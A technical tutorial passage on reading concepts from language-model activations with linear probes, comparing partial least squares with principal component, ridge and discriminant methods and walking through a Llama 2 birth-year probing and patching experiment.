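# Reading concepts from model activations when features are correlated and samples are few

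## Why reading a concept from activations is a hard regression problem

A neural network computes its output in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, try to find out what those numbers encode. For example, they might test whether a person's year of birth can be recovered from the numbers a language model produces when it answers questions about that person. They usually do this with regression, which means collecting the numbers for a set of inputs, labelling each input, and fitting a formula that predicts the label from the numbers. This is hard because each list has thousands of entries, many entries rise and fall together, and there are often only tens to a thousand labelled examples.

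### Activations, probes and concept directions

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding the outputs of two blocks to the vector at each position. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the activation is its value at one layer and one token position, a vector of d numbers.

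In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, for example, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" about 1,000 well-known people. Each question yields an activation for every token at every layer. They kept only the activation at the last token of the person's name, in a layer about three tenths of the way through the network. This activation is a vector with 5,120 entries. The label is the year the model answers, whether or not it is correct, because the aim is to learn what the model encodes.

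Stacking the activations as rows gives a matrix X with n = 1,000 rows and d = 5,120 columns, and the years form a vector y of length 1,000. A linear probe predicts the year for an activation x as w·x + b, where w is a vector of 5,120 coefficients and b is a constant. Fitting the probe leaves the network unchanged. If the year varies along one line in activation space, that line is the concept direction, and we hope the regression will find it.

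Linear probing predates large language models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces it to Alain and Bengio, who showed in 2016 that linear probes could detect features such as the presence of a cat or dog increasingly well in the deeper layers of vision models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later use by Bürger and colleagues, who collected activations while a model processed true and false statements and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier worked on the early to middle layers, but in later layers the information either disappeared or was no longer linearly separable.

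### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe needs the concept to lie along a line, or close to one. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts do. The most familiar example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. The pattern was less consistent than that example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

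Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the claim, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong form: days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and token position, which a recurrent network encodes in concentric shells. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it allows any given concept to be an exception.

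A claim that a model represents a concept should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. It should also state whether it means only that a linear map can recover the concept from the activations, or also that the model uses the concept to produce its output. A probe can establish only the first. The result also depends on how the concept is labelled. Linear probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy when each piece was labelled "black" or "white", but 99% when the labels were "mine" or "yours". A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is missing, because the label may be wrong or the encoding may be curved.

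A line is a natural guess for birth years because years have an order, and Heinzerling and Inui expected a model that handles years well to reflect that order. Even if the guess is right, the line still has to be estimated from 1,000 people.

### More coefficients than examples

Ordinary least squares picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xw‖². We omit the constant b because it doesn't affect what follows. There is normally one solution when there are fewer coefficients than examples, but when there are more, infinitely many choices of w fit the examples exactly.

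When a probe has more coefficients than training examples, different coefficient vectors can fit the data equally well. If the only example has activation (1, 2) and label 5, the probe must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The vectors (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all do, yet they point in quite different directions. The birth-year problem has 1,000 equations in 5,120 unknowns, so at least 4,120 independent directions v satisfy Xv = 0. Adding any multiple of such a v to a solution doesn't change any prediction on the 1,000 people.

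This argument holds whatever the labels mean. If X has rank n, meaning that no activation in the sample is a linear combination of the others, then Xw = y has infinitely many solutions for any y, as *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) points out. If the years of birth were shuffled among the 1,000 people, a linear probe would still reproduce all of them. In the same paper, an image network trained on ten classes of pictures with random labels reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. For linear models, *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) places the threshold for fitting random labels at n = d when the data have full rank, and at n equal to the rank when they do not.

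Software usually returns the shortest of the infinitely many solutions w. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) calls this the minimum-norm or "ridgeless" estimator. It is the limit of ridge regression, which penalizes long coefficient vectors, as the penalty goes to zero. Gradient descent started from zero also converges to it. The shortest solution is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so it has no component along the 4,120 or more directions in which the sample has no data. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) shows that if part of the true coefficient vector lies in those directions, the estimate misses that part even when the labels have no noise.

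A model that fits its training examples perfectly can still predict new ones well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* also reports that a model fitted exactly to images of handwritten digits, without a penalty, misclassified only 1.2% of new digits. A perfect score on the training examples therefore doesn't show whether a model will do well or badly on new ones.

### Collinearity and the small singular values

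Even where the data do constrain w, they constrain it very unevenly. Predictors are collinear when some of them are nearly linear combinations of others, and the singular value decomposition of X shows what this does to the coefficients. The decomposition writes X as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ. The vₖ are directions in activation space at right angles to one another, each σₖ (a singular value) measures how far the samples spread along vₖ, and uₖ records where each sample falls along it. In these terms the minimum-norm solution is

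ŵ = Σₖ (1/σₖ) (uₖ·y) vₖ

so the regression measures how well the samples' positions along vₖ match the labels, then divides by the spread. Labels contain noise, and the division acts on the noise as well. McKelvey shows that its contribution to the variance grows as 1/σₖ². If the samples spread 100 times as far along one direction as along another, noise of the same size disturbs the second coefficient 100 times as much, and the variance of that disturbance is 10,000 times as large.

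When new activations also vary little along vₖ, an inflated coefficient there does limited damage to predictions because it multiplies a small number, but it still distorts ŵ. A probe can therefore predict birth years tolerably well while ŵ points far from the direction along which the model encodes them, which matters to anyone who wants the direction itself.

Adding examples does not always reduce error. McKelvey holds the number of samples fixed and adds coefficients one at a time. The smallest singular value never increases until there are as many coefficients as samples, and never decreases after that. Error from noise is generally highest when the two numbers are equal. The same theorem applies with rows and columns exchanged, so it also covers adding samples while the number of coefficients stays fixed. An unpenalised probe on the 5,120 dimensions can therefore do worse when fitted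 on 5,000 people than on 1,000.

### How unevenly activations vary

How bad this is in practice depends on how unequal the spreads are. Principal component analysis is the standard way to measure this. It finds the direction of greatest variance in the activations, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, applied it to the residual streams of six language models with around 5,000 dimensions. Thirty components accounted for 40–90% of the variance. Their prompts all followed one rigid question-and-answer pattern, which probably raises the figure.

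In at least one small model, variance is even more concentrated on more varied text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures 65,705 activations of Pythia-160M on 88 articles. The first component holds 5.0% of the variance at the embedding and 93.3% at layer 4, where the second holds 0.74%. The variance of the coefficient noise therefore differs by a factor of about 126 between those two directions. In untrained copies of the model, the first component holds at most about 5% at any layer, so training causes the concentration.

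It is not universal, though. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, counted how many directions hold 90% of the variance at the final layer of six models:

| Model | Dimensions | Directions holding 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 335 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 723 |

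The Qwen models' activations look well spread here, but a single direction dominates at their middle layers, much as in GPT-2. How well conditioned the regression is therefore depends on both the model and the layer.

Simplifying the regression by keeping only the few high-variance directions risks discarding directions that matter more to the model's output. Quemy shifted GPT-2's final activations by equal amounts along different directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed in nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions. The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions of greatest variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

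Concepts can also lie along directions with little variance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that separates true from false accounts for an average of 7.5% of the variance across nine tasks at one layer, and for 0.49% in one of them. The highest-variance direction orthogonal to it accounts for an average of 26.9%. Other information lies along directions with more variance. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), probes for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to hidden states needed roughly the first 64 to 128 components and gained little from more. Because variance alone is a poor guide to where a concept is, methods such as partial least squares also use the labels to choose directions.

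### Scoring a probe

The usual score for a numerical label is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the predicted year for person i and ȳ the average year. A perfect probe scores 1. One that answers with the average for everybody scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Spearman correlation compares only the order. It replaces both sets of values by their ranks and correlates the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever a higher value on one side always goes with a higher value on the other. Three people born in 1900, 1910 and 1920, each placed ten years too late, give a Spearman correlation of 1 and an R² of −0.5. Spearman suits questions about whether one quantity rises with another, R² questions about how close the predictions come.

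Neither means much on the examples used for fitting, because a probe with d greater than n can fit any target perfectly. Held-out evaluation scores the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes probes trained to name points on paths through small graph puzzles, using activations of Gemma 4 31B with 5,376 dimensions and 2,625 training examples. They scored 0.80–0.93 on the training puzzles and 0.24–0.31 on new ones. The probes had penalties and a restricted form, so this case differs from the textbook failure of least squares, and the paper does not settle on a single cause.

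The data split also matters. That experiment kept all 16 variants of a puzzle on the same side of the split, because a probe trained on one variant may recognise the others. The equivalent for birth years is to test the probe on people who are absent from the training data, not just on reworded questions about the same people.

Shuffling the labels gives a second check. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies it to probes that predict whether a model's medical answer is correct, scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. With real labels, the scores run from 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, they average 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best single layer still reaches 0.622 because picking the best of many layers can inflate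 the score. Lee and Vijayan also ran a shuffled control, and their R² fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. But each of their regressions had only three free parameters for 1,000 examples, so it could barely fit noise. With 5,120 coefficients, the same control would have given an R² of 1 on the training examples.

### Two separate difficulties

The problems so far are all problems of estimation, because the sample is too small and too unevenly spread to determine the direction. Penalties, a better choice of components and more labelled people all help, and held-out scores show whether they have helped.

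The other difficulty is that the activation encodes much else besides the year of birth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when the directions of two features overlap, a readout along one also picks up the other whenever both are present. The labels can also be correlated, since people born later tend to start their careers later. A probe that relied on the start of the career would predict birth years well, even for held-out people, because the two dates are correlated among them too. Training on ten times as many people from the same population might not correct that mistake.

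## How partial least squares finds a direction, and how its rivals differ

### From spectra to activations

Chemists faced this regression problem decades before anyone fitted a probe to a language model. A laboratory can estimate the chemical composition of meat or cereal from its near-infrared spectrum, which records how much light the sample reflects at each wavelength. Helland (1988), in *On the structure of partial least squares regression*, noted that these measurements are collinear and can number several hundred, often more than there are samples. Many commercial instruments avoided this problem by using only a few wavelengths, which he thought probably discarded information.

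Spectral data closely resemble activations. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) uses two standard sets of spectra. The gasoline set has 60 samples and 401 columns. The Tecator set has 215 samples and 100 columns, and its first principal component holds 98.6% of the variance, which makes its variance even more concentrated than that of layer 4 of Pythia-160M.

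Partial least squares (PLS) became a standard method for such data, but the statistician Herman Wold developed it to model systems driven by variables that nobody observes directly. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, trace it to an iterative method that Wold published in 1966, while Del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023), in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, trace it to a 1977 paper by Noonan and Wold that set out the NIPALS (non-linear iterative partial least squares) algorithm. The shorter name PLS dates from the end of the 1970s, according to *Commented Timeline*, a history of the method.

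Wold (1983), in *Systems Analysis by Partial Least Squares*, still presented partial least squares as a tool for studying systems. By then his son Svante, a chemist who had coined the word "chemometrics" for the statistics of chemical measurement, was working with Harald Martens and others to adapt it for calibrating instruments. It has since spread to genomics and neuroscience.

Helland pointed out that calibration predicts causes from their effects. The composition of the meat determines its spectrum, but the regression predicts composition from the spectrum. Likewise, the network turns a concept into an activation, and a probe predicts the concept from the activation. The best vector for reading a concept may therefore differ from the vector along which the network encodes it.

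### One component at a time

The version for a single label starts by subtracting the average activation from every row of X and the average label from y. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the weights w = Xᵀy and rescale them to length 1.
2. Compute the scores t = Xw.
3. Regress the label on the scores, which gives the slope q = (y·t)/(t·t), and regress every column of X on the scores, which gives the loadings p = Xᵀt/(t·t).
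4. Replace X by X − tpᵀ and y by y − qt.

Each pass yields one component. In the birth-year experiment, with 1,000 people and 5,120-dimensional activations, the weights are 5,120 numbers, each proportional to the covariance between one entry of the activation and the birth year. The scores are 1,000 numbers, one per person. The loadings are 5,120 numbers, each giving how much one entry of the activation rises when the score rises by one. We use the weights to compute the scores from the activations, and the loadings to reconstruct the activations from the scores. The word "partial" comes from the simple one-variable regressions in the third step.

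The fourth step removes from X everything the scores can account for, so each new set of scores is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. After K components, the prediction is the average label plus q₁t₁ + … + q_K t_K.

The second weight vector applies to what is left of the activations after the first subtraction, so applying it to the original activations doesn't give the second scores. Del Val and colleagues give the correction needed to find a direction in the original activations. If W holds the weight vectors as columns and P the loadings, multiplying the original centred activations by R = W(PᵀW)⁻¹ gives the scores directly. The sum of R's columns, each multiplied by its slope q, is a single coefficient vector that we can compare with the one from least squares.

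There is a simple argument for the choice of weights, although Helland considered it probably the most poorly motivated part of the algorithm. The covariance between the scores Xw and the label is w·(Xᵀy)/n, which is largest among vectors w of length 1 when w points the same way as Xᵀy. The first component therefore covaries most strongly with the label. Each later component has the largest covariance possible among those whose scores are uncorrelated with all earlier scores.

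Covariance combines two quantities:

cov(t, y)² = var(t) · corr(t, y)² · var(y)

Principal component analysis maximises var(t) without using the label. Canonical correlation analysis maximises corr(t, y), regardless of how much the samples vary along that direction. PLS maximises the product of the two, which steers it away from directions where the samples barely vary and a high correlation may be due to chance.

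Partial least squares can also favor an unrelated direction with high variance, because it weights directions by their covariance with the label, which is the product of correlation and standard deviation. In a sample of 100, an unrelated direction typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with the label by chance. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the first principal component has about 11 times the standard deviation of the second. If a concept lay exactly along the second component and correlated perfectly with its label, the first component, with a chance correlation of 0.1, would still have slightly more covariance with the label and would get the larger weight.

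Like ridge regression, PLS depends on the units of its predictors, so rescaling the columns changes the direction it finds. Analysts often divide each column by its standard deviation. This helps when the dominant direction lies along a few entries of the activation, but much less when it is spread over many.

### A yes-or-no label gives the difference of means

For a binary label, the first weight vector has a familiar form. Suppose n₊ examples have the label 1 and n₋ have the label 0, with n examples in all. The average label is n₊/n. After centring, each positive example therefore has the label 1 − n₊/n = n₋/n, and each negative example has −n₊/n. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the average activations of the two groups. The positive examples add up to n₊μ₊ and the negative ones to n₋μ₋, so

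Xᵀy = (n₋/n)·n₊μ₊ − (n₊/n)·n₋μ₋ = (n₊n₋/n)(μ₊ − μ₋)

With 400 positive and 600 negative examples, the factor in front is 240. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes this factor and leaves the direction of the difference of means. Coding the label as 1 and −1, or as 7 and 3, would change only the factor.

One-component PLS on a binary label therefore takes the difference of means as its direction, then sets the scale with a one-variable regression. Neither step inverts a matrix or divides by a small singular value, so the result stays stable when there are many more dimensions than examples. With a numerical label such as year of birth, Xᵀy is also a weighted sum of the activations, where each person's weight is their birth year minus the average year.

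### What further components add

The second weight vector comes from the label's residual, y − qXw. Multiplying this by Xᵀ gives

Xᵀy − q(XᵀX)w

(The subtraction from X has no effect here, because the residual has no covariance with the first scores.) Since w is a rescaled Xᵀy, the second weight vector is a weighted sum of Xᵀy and (XᵀX)Xᵀy. Each further component brings in one more multiplication by XᵀX. The first K weight vectors together span

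Xᵀy, (XᵀX)Xᵀy, …, (XᵀX)ᴷ⁻¹Xᵀy

which mathematicians call a Krylov space. Del Val and colleagues give a short proof that K-component PLS picks, out of all coefficient vectors in this space, the one with the smallest squared error on the training examples. PLS is thus least squares with a restriction on where the answer may lie, and every added component loosens the restriction.

In the singular value decomposition of X, the least squares coefficient along the direction vₖ is (uₖ·y)/σₖ, while Xᵀy has the entry σₖ(uₖ·y), which is σₖ² times as large. The ratio of a method's coefficient along vₖ to the least squares coefficient is usually called the shrinkage factor (*The geometry of PLS shrinkages*, 2025). With one PLS component, the factor is σₖ²/m, where m is an average of the squared singular values that gives more weight to directions with more covariance with the label. PLS therefore shrinks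 coefficients along directions with little variance to a small fraction of their least squares values, but despite the factor's name, it enlarges coefficients along directions whose squared singular value exceeds m.

Each multiplication by XᵀX multiplies the entry along vₖ by another σₖ². With K components, the factor is therefore a polynomial of degree K in σₖ² with no constant term, which leaves K free coefficients. To reproduce least squares, the polynomial must equal 1 at every non-zero σₖ², and K coefficients are enough for K distinct values. PLS therefore reaches least squares once K equals the number of distinct non-zero squared singular values. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki add that only the values whose directions covary with the label need to be counted.

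In the birth-year problem, PLS could use up to 999 components, because centring 1,000 rows removes one dimension. With all the components included, it reaches the minimum-norm least-squares solution. The number of components controls regularisation in PLS, as the penalty does in ridge regression. For a binary label, PLS with one component gives the difference of means, and adding components moves the fit towards least squares.

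In practice, the fit gets close to that end point much sooner. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built artificial labels from three directions in GloVe word vectors, using 4,000 examples with 300 dimensions. The similarity between the PLS coefficient vector and a lightly stabilised least squares solution was about 0.69 after one component and at least 0.98 after ten, where 1 is a perfect match. The labels were a single weighted sum of the word vectors' entries, so there was only one direction to find. Components two to ten corrected the first one and did not represent nine further concepts.

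PLS is the same procedure as the conjugate gradient method in numerical analysis, which solves large systems of linear equations by successive approximation. *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent* (2009) describes K-component PLS as that method stopped after K steps. It also points out that the coefficients are not a linear function of the labels, because the labels determine both the Krylov space and the fit within it. Standard errors for ordinary regression therefore don't apply. In 1988 Helland wrote that the main drawback of PLS was that its results had no known distribution, and testing whether a component is signal rather than noise still requires special methods.

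*PLS* (2014), a paper on the method's algebra, cites proofs that the coefficient vector never gets shorter when a component is added and is never longer than the least squares solution. PLS can therefore amplify single directions while shortening the vector as a whole.

### What the rivals do with low-variance directions

The main alternatives differ from PLS mostly in how they treat directions along which the activations vary little.

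Principal component regression finds the principal components of X, keeps those with the most variance and regresses the label on them. Its shrinkage factor is 1 for every direction it keeps and 0 for the rest. It chooses which directions to keep without using the labels, so it can discard a low-variance concept. *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning* (De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of methods that compress data with principal components before making predictions.

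Ridge regression discards nothing. In the notation of Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, it adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error. The factor is

σₖ²/(σₖ² + λ)

A direction keeps half of its least squares coefficient when σₖ² equals λ, 99% when σₖ² is 100λ, and 1% when σₖ² is λ/100. The labels can influence how much a direction keeps only through λ, which the analyst usually tunes on held-out examples. Once λ is fixed, two directions with equal variance shrink by the same factor, even if only one of them carries information about the concept.

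PLS uses the labels from the start, so it can keep a low-variance direction that covaries with them. It also favors directions with higher variance, so the low-variance direction may appear only in the second or a later component.

It is hard to say in general which of these methods is best. Lu and colleagues compare them with an ideal filter, the set of factors that would give the lowest prediction error if the analyst knew the true covariances and coefficients. When the concept is equally likely to lie along any direction, the ideal filter is a ridge filter. For other data, the ideal factor can exceed 1, or fall as the variance rises. The polynomials of PLS can produce either pattern, but ridge and principal component regression can produce neither.

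The spread of the singular values also matters. In numerical comparisons by del Val and colleagues, principal component regression did best when a few directions had most of the variance, and PLS did best when the eigenvalues (the squared singular values, up to a constant) fell into a few clusters. Clusters help PLS because a low-degree polynomial can come close to 1 at a few clusters but not at many scattered values. Activations with one dominant direction look more like the first case, but that favours principal component regression only if the concept lies along the dominant directions.

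Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for yes-or-no labels, goes the opposite way from dropping low-variance directions. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two groups:

w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Least squares on a binary label gives a vector with the same direction, so PLS also reaches this direction after enough components. Multiplying by the inverse of S divides the difference in means along each principal direction by the variance there. This helps a lot when the means really differ along a low-variance direction, but it amplifies sampling error when they differ there only because the sample is small. When there are more dimensions than examples, S has no inverse, so the analyst first has to add a penalty or restrict the directions.

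### Two correlated concepts

A small example shows how these choices affect the direction. Suppose an activation is x = a·u + b·v, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors and a and b are the amounts of two concepts. Both amounts have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. They might be a person's year of birth and the year their career started, both standardised. The label is a, without noise, and the sample is large enough to treat the covariances as exact. Because u and v are orthogonal, the direction overlap is zero and only the labels are correlated.

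The covariance of the label with the position along u is 1, and with the position along v it is 0.8. The first weight vector is therefore proportional to u + 0.8v, although the network encodes the label along u alone. The scores are a + 0.8b, up to scale. Their covariance with a is 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.64, and their variance is

1 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92

The slope is 1.64/2.92 = 0.56, which makes the prediction 0.56a + 0.45b. Its R² is 1.64²/2.92 = 0.92.

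If we hold a fixed and raise b by one, the probe's prediction rises by 0.45, nearly as much as it does when a rises by one and b stays fixed. Because a and b usually vary together in the sample, the probe still has an R² of 0.92, which would count as a success on most benchmarks. On people for whom a and b are uncorrelated, the same probe would have an R² of 0.61.

A binary label would not help. If a and b are jointly normal and the label records only whether a is above 0, the positive examples have a higher average a than the negative examples. The gap in average b is 0.8 times as large, so the difference of means again points along u + 0.8v.

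The second component starts from the residual, 0.44a − 0.45b. Reading it from the activations and adding it to the first prediction gives exactly a. Two components are enough because this example has two principal directions. The shared direction, u + v, has a variance of 1.8. The contrast, u − v, which is needed to tell a from b, has a variance of only 0.2. After one component, the fit has 101% of the least squares coefficient along the shared direction but only 11% along the contrast.

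The rivals differ in how much of the contrast they keep:

| Method | Prediction | R² in the sample | R² if a and b were uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression, one component | 0.50a + 0.50b | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| PLS, one component | 0.56a + 0.45b | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2n | 0.70a + 0.20b | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| PLS, two components, or least squares | a | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four methods score between 0.90 and 1.00 in the sample, while the last column ranges from 0.50 to 1.00. Ridge would come closer to a with a smaller penalty, and with a larger penalty the ratio of its two coefficients would approach that of one-component PLS.

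De-Diego and colleagues change the weights to avoid a second attribute. Each weight vector maximises the squared covariance with the label minus η times the squared covariance with that attribute. In the example, a very large η gives scores proportional to a − 0.8b. These scores are uncorrelated with b, but they still fall when b rises and a stays fixed. They also discard the part of a that varies with b, and this loss grows with the correlation.

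Least squares performs best here because the activations contain only a and b and the goal is to predict a. Suppose instead that the two concepts are uncorrelated but the network encodes them along overlapping directions, a along u and b along 0.6u + 0.8v. The covariance of the activation with a now equals u, so the first PLS weight vector is the encoding direction. It is a mediocre probe because its scores are a + 0.6b, which predict a with an R² of 0.74. Least squares returns u − 0.75v, which is orthogonal to b's direction and recovers a perfectly.

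Adding that least squares vector to an activation, however, would raise a by about 1.56 and lower b by about 0.94, whereas adding u would change a alone. For uncorrelated concepts, the difference of means is therefore better for changing a concept in the network, and discriminant analysis or least squares is better for reading it. When the labels are correlated, adding the difference of means changes b as well as a, as with the earlier vector u + 0.8v.

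### When noise swamps the contrast

With exact covariances, the second component corrects the error in the first. In a finite sample, it has to be estimated from a much weaker signal than the first. In the example with correlated labels, the vector of covariances between the activation and the label has length 1.28. After the first component is subtracted, the vector of covariances with the residual has length 0.13, about a tenth as long, and it contains all the sample's information about the difference between a and b.

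Now suppose the activation also has 5,000 other directions, each with a variance of 0.04 and none related to a or b. With 1,000 examples, each of these directions covaries slightly with the label by chance. Together, these chance covariances form a vector of length about 0.45, much shorter than the signal's 1.28, so the first weight vector still points mostly the right way. For the second component, the chance covariances with the residual form a vector of length about 0.13, the same as the signal, so noise makes up about half of the second weight vector's squared length.

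Noise in the labels makes matters worse. If the label is a plus random error with the same variance as a, the signal is still about twice as long as the noise in the first weight vector, but only about half as long in the second. The first component removes the part of the label it explains, but a does not explain the random error, so most of that error stays in the residual that the second component has to fit.

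A higher label correlation shrinks the contrast further. The variance of (a − b)/√2 is 1 − ρ, which is 0.2 in the example and 0.05 when ρ is 0.95. More examples help because chance covariances shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many examples. Examples in which the two labels differ help more directly, since they raise the variance of the contrast.

These figures match the general behaviour Lu and colleagues describe. As components are added, the prediction error of PLS first falls and then rises towards that of least squares. They attribute the rise to PLS using the same examples to construct the Krylov space and to choose the coefficients within it. When there are about as many dimensions as examples, the training error no longer reliably indicates the error on new examples. They also cite Chun and Keleş's result that the PLS coefficients need not converge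 to the true ones as the sample grows if the number of dimensions grows in proportion.

Their remedy keeps the Krylov space but changes how the coefficients are chosen. For each example, they rebuild the vectors Xᵀy, (XᵀX)Xᵀy and so on without that example, then use them to predict the omitted example. They pick the coefficients that minimise the error across these predictions. In their simulations this was more accurate than PLS in every setting, by up to 63%, and extra components did little damage. The simulations measured prediction accuracy, which can be a poor guide to whether a probe has separated two correlated concepts, as the table above shows.

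The usual, simpler remedy is to fit PLS with one component, then two, then more, and keep the number that predicts held-out examples best. In the example without noise, the second component can raise R² only from 0.92 to 1.00, so a selection rule that prefers the smaller model when scores are close may stop at one component and return u + 0.8v.

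## Birth years and populations in Llama 2

The birth-year experiment used as the example so far is an early application of PLS to language-model activations. Heinzerling and Inui applied PLS to six numeric properties, then tested whether moving an activation along a PLS component changes the number the model gives.

### The model's own answers as labels

The six properties are year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, Heinzerling and Inui sampled 1,000 popular entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted an entity as popular if it ranked in the top tenth by a combination of Wikidata links and Wikipedia article length. They asked the model one question about each entity, such as "How high is Sondrio?", and kept the activation at the last token of the entity's name.

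Llama 2 computes each activation from the tokens up to that point. In the question "In what year was Nina Foch born?", the name comes before "born", so the activation at the end of the name can reflect who she is and that the question asks for a year, but not that it asks for her birth year.

For every property, the label is again the model's own answer, right or wrong. For example, the death-year data include Spock, the Star Trek character. His label is the year the model gives, even if it differs from the 2263 listed in Wikidata.

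This choice keeps factual mistakes from counting as noise. The regression tests whether the activation at the name determines the answer, and a wrong answer can be just as predictable as a right one. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the model knows the facts, since a model that guessed people's birth years from how old-fashioned their names sound could also score well.

### What the component counts measure

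For Llama 2 13B, five of the six properties reach an R² of at least 0.79:

| Property | Best R² | Components at best R² | Components for 95% of it | Components for 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

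These scores are evidently for entities not used in the fit, because the score for elevation peaks at three components. On the fitted examples, R² would keep rising towards 1 as PLS added components.

Elevation also has the lowest R² in the three other models that Heinzerling and Inui tested (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B), between 0.23 and 0.41. Birth year scores 0.90, 0.89 and 0.75 in the same models.

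They ran one control that shuffled the labels among the entities and another that replaced the activations with random vectors. PLS found no predictive components in either case, which rules out a chance fit. Neither control rules out a probe that relies on something correlated with the label, such as the start of a person's career, because shuffling the labels removes that correlation too.

Regression on principal components needed many more components than PLS to predict the same answers. Heinzerling and Inui compare their best fits, which use 2 to 17 components, with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark used in 2023 to read places and dates from Llama 2. They conclude that numeric properties take up fewer dimensions than earlier work suggested, and that two to six dimensions are enough to reach 95% of the attainable R².

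The comparison shows that the information isn't concentrated in the directions of greatest variance. It is weaker evidence about how many dimensions the information occupies, because PLS combines its components into a single coefficient vector. The R² of 0.91 for birth year therefore comes from one direction in activation space, which PLS found in seven steps.

The first step accounts for 50–60% of that score, and the rest comes from corrections, which can have several causes. PLS may be removing variation unrelated to birth years, as it did with the artificial GloVe labels. The model may also combine several quantities into its answer or encode the year along a curve.

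Heinzerling and Inui caution that these numbers may not be small, because other researchers have estimated that the activations of various language models effectively vary in only about 10 to 70 dimensions. If the figure for Llama 2 7B were 10, the ten components needed for its latitude fit would cover all the dimensions in which its activations effectively vary.

Population also poses a problem of scale, because the method fits the quantities as the model outputs them, and populations range from thousands to billions. Among the paper's ten example places, one with 8 million people accounts for 73% of the variance in the true populations. An R² of 0.79 on such labels mostly measures whether the probe identifies the few largest places, and gives little information about whether it can tell a town of 9,000 from one of 50,000.

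### Patching along one component

A probe can read a number that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the number, Heinzerling and Inui changed activations while it was running, a technique called patching, and recorded its answers.

They expect to find monotonic representations. A property has a monotonic representation if there is a vector u such that the activations of any two entities with different values of the property differ by a multiple of u, and the multiple grows with the difference in value. People differ in much more than their year of birth, so no pair of activations meets this definition exactly. The experiment tests a consequence of the definition, that adding a larger multiple of u to a person's activation should make the model output a later birth year.

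The test runs as follows:

1. Fit PLS to the 1,000 training entities and take one component as the direction u.
2. Choose 80 edit strengths that cover the range of the training entities' positions along u.
3. Ask about one of 100 held-out entities, adding the instruction "One word answer only".
4. While the model processes the question, add the edit strength times u to the activations at the last token of the name and at up to three neighbouring tokens, in five consecutive layers.
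5. Record the number the model states, repeat for every strength, and compute the Spearman correlation between the strengths and the stated numbers.

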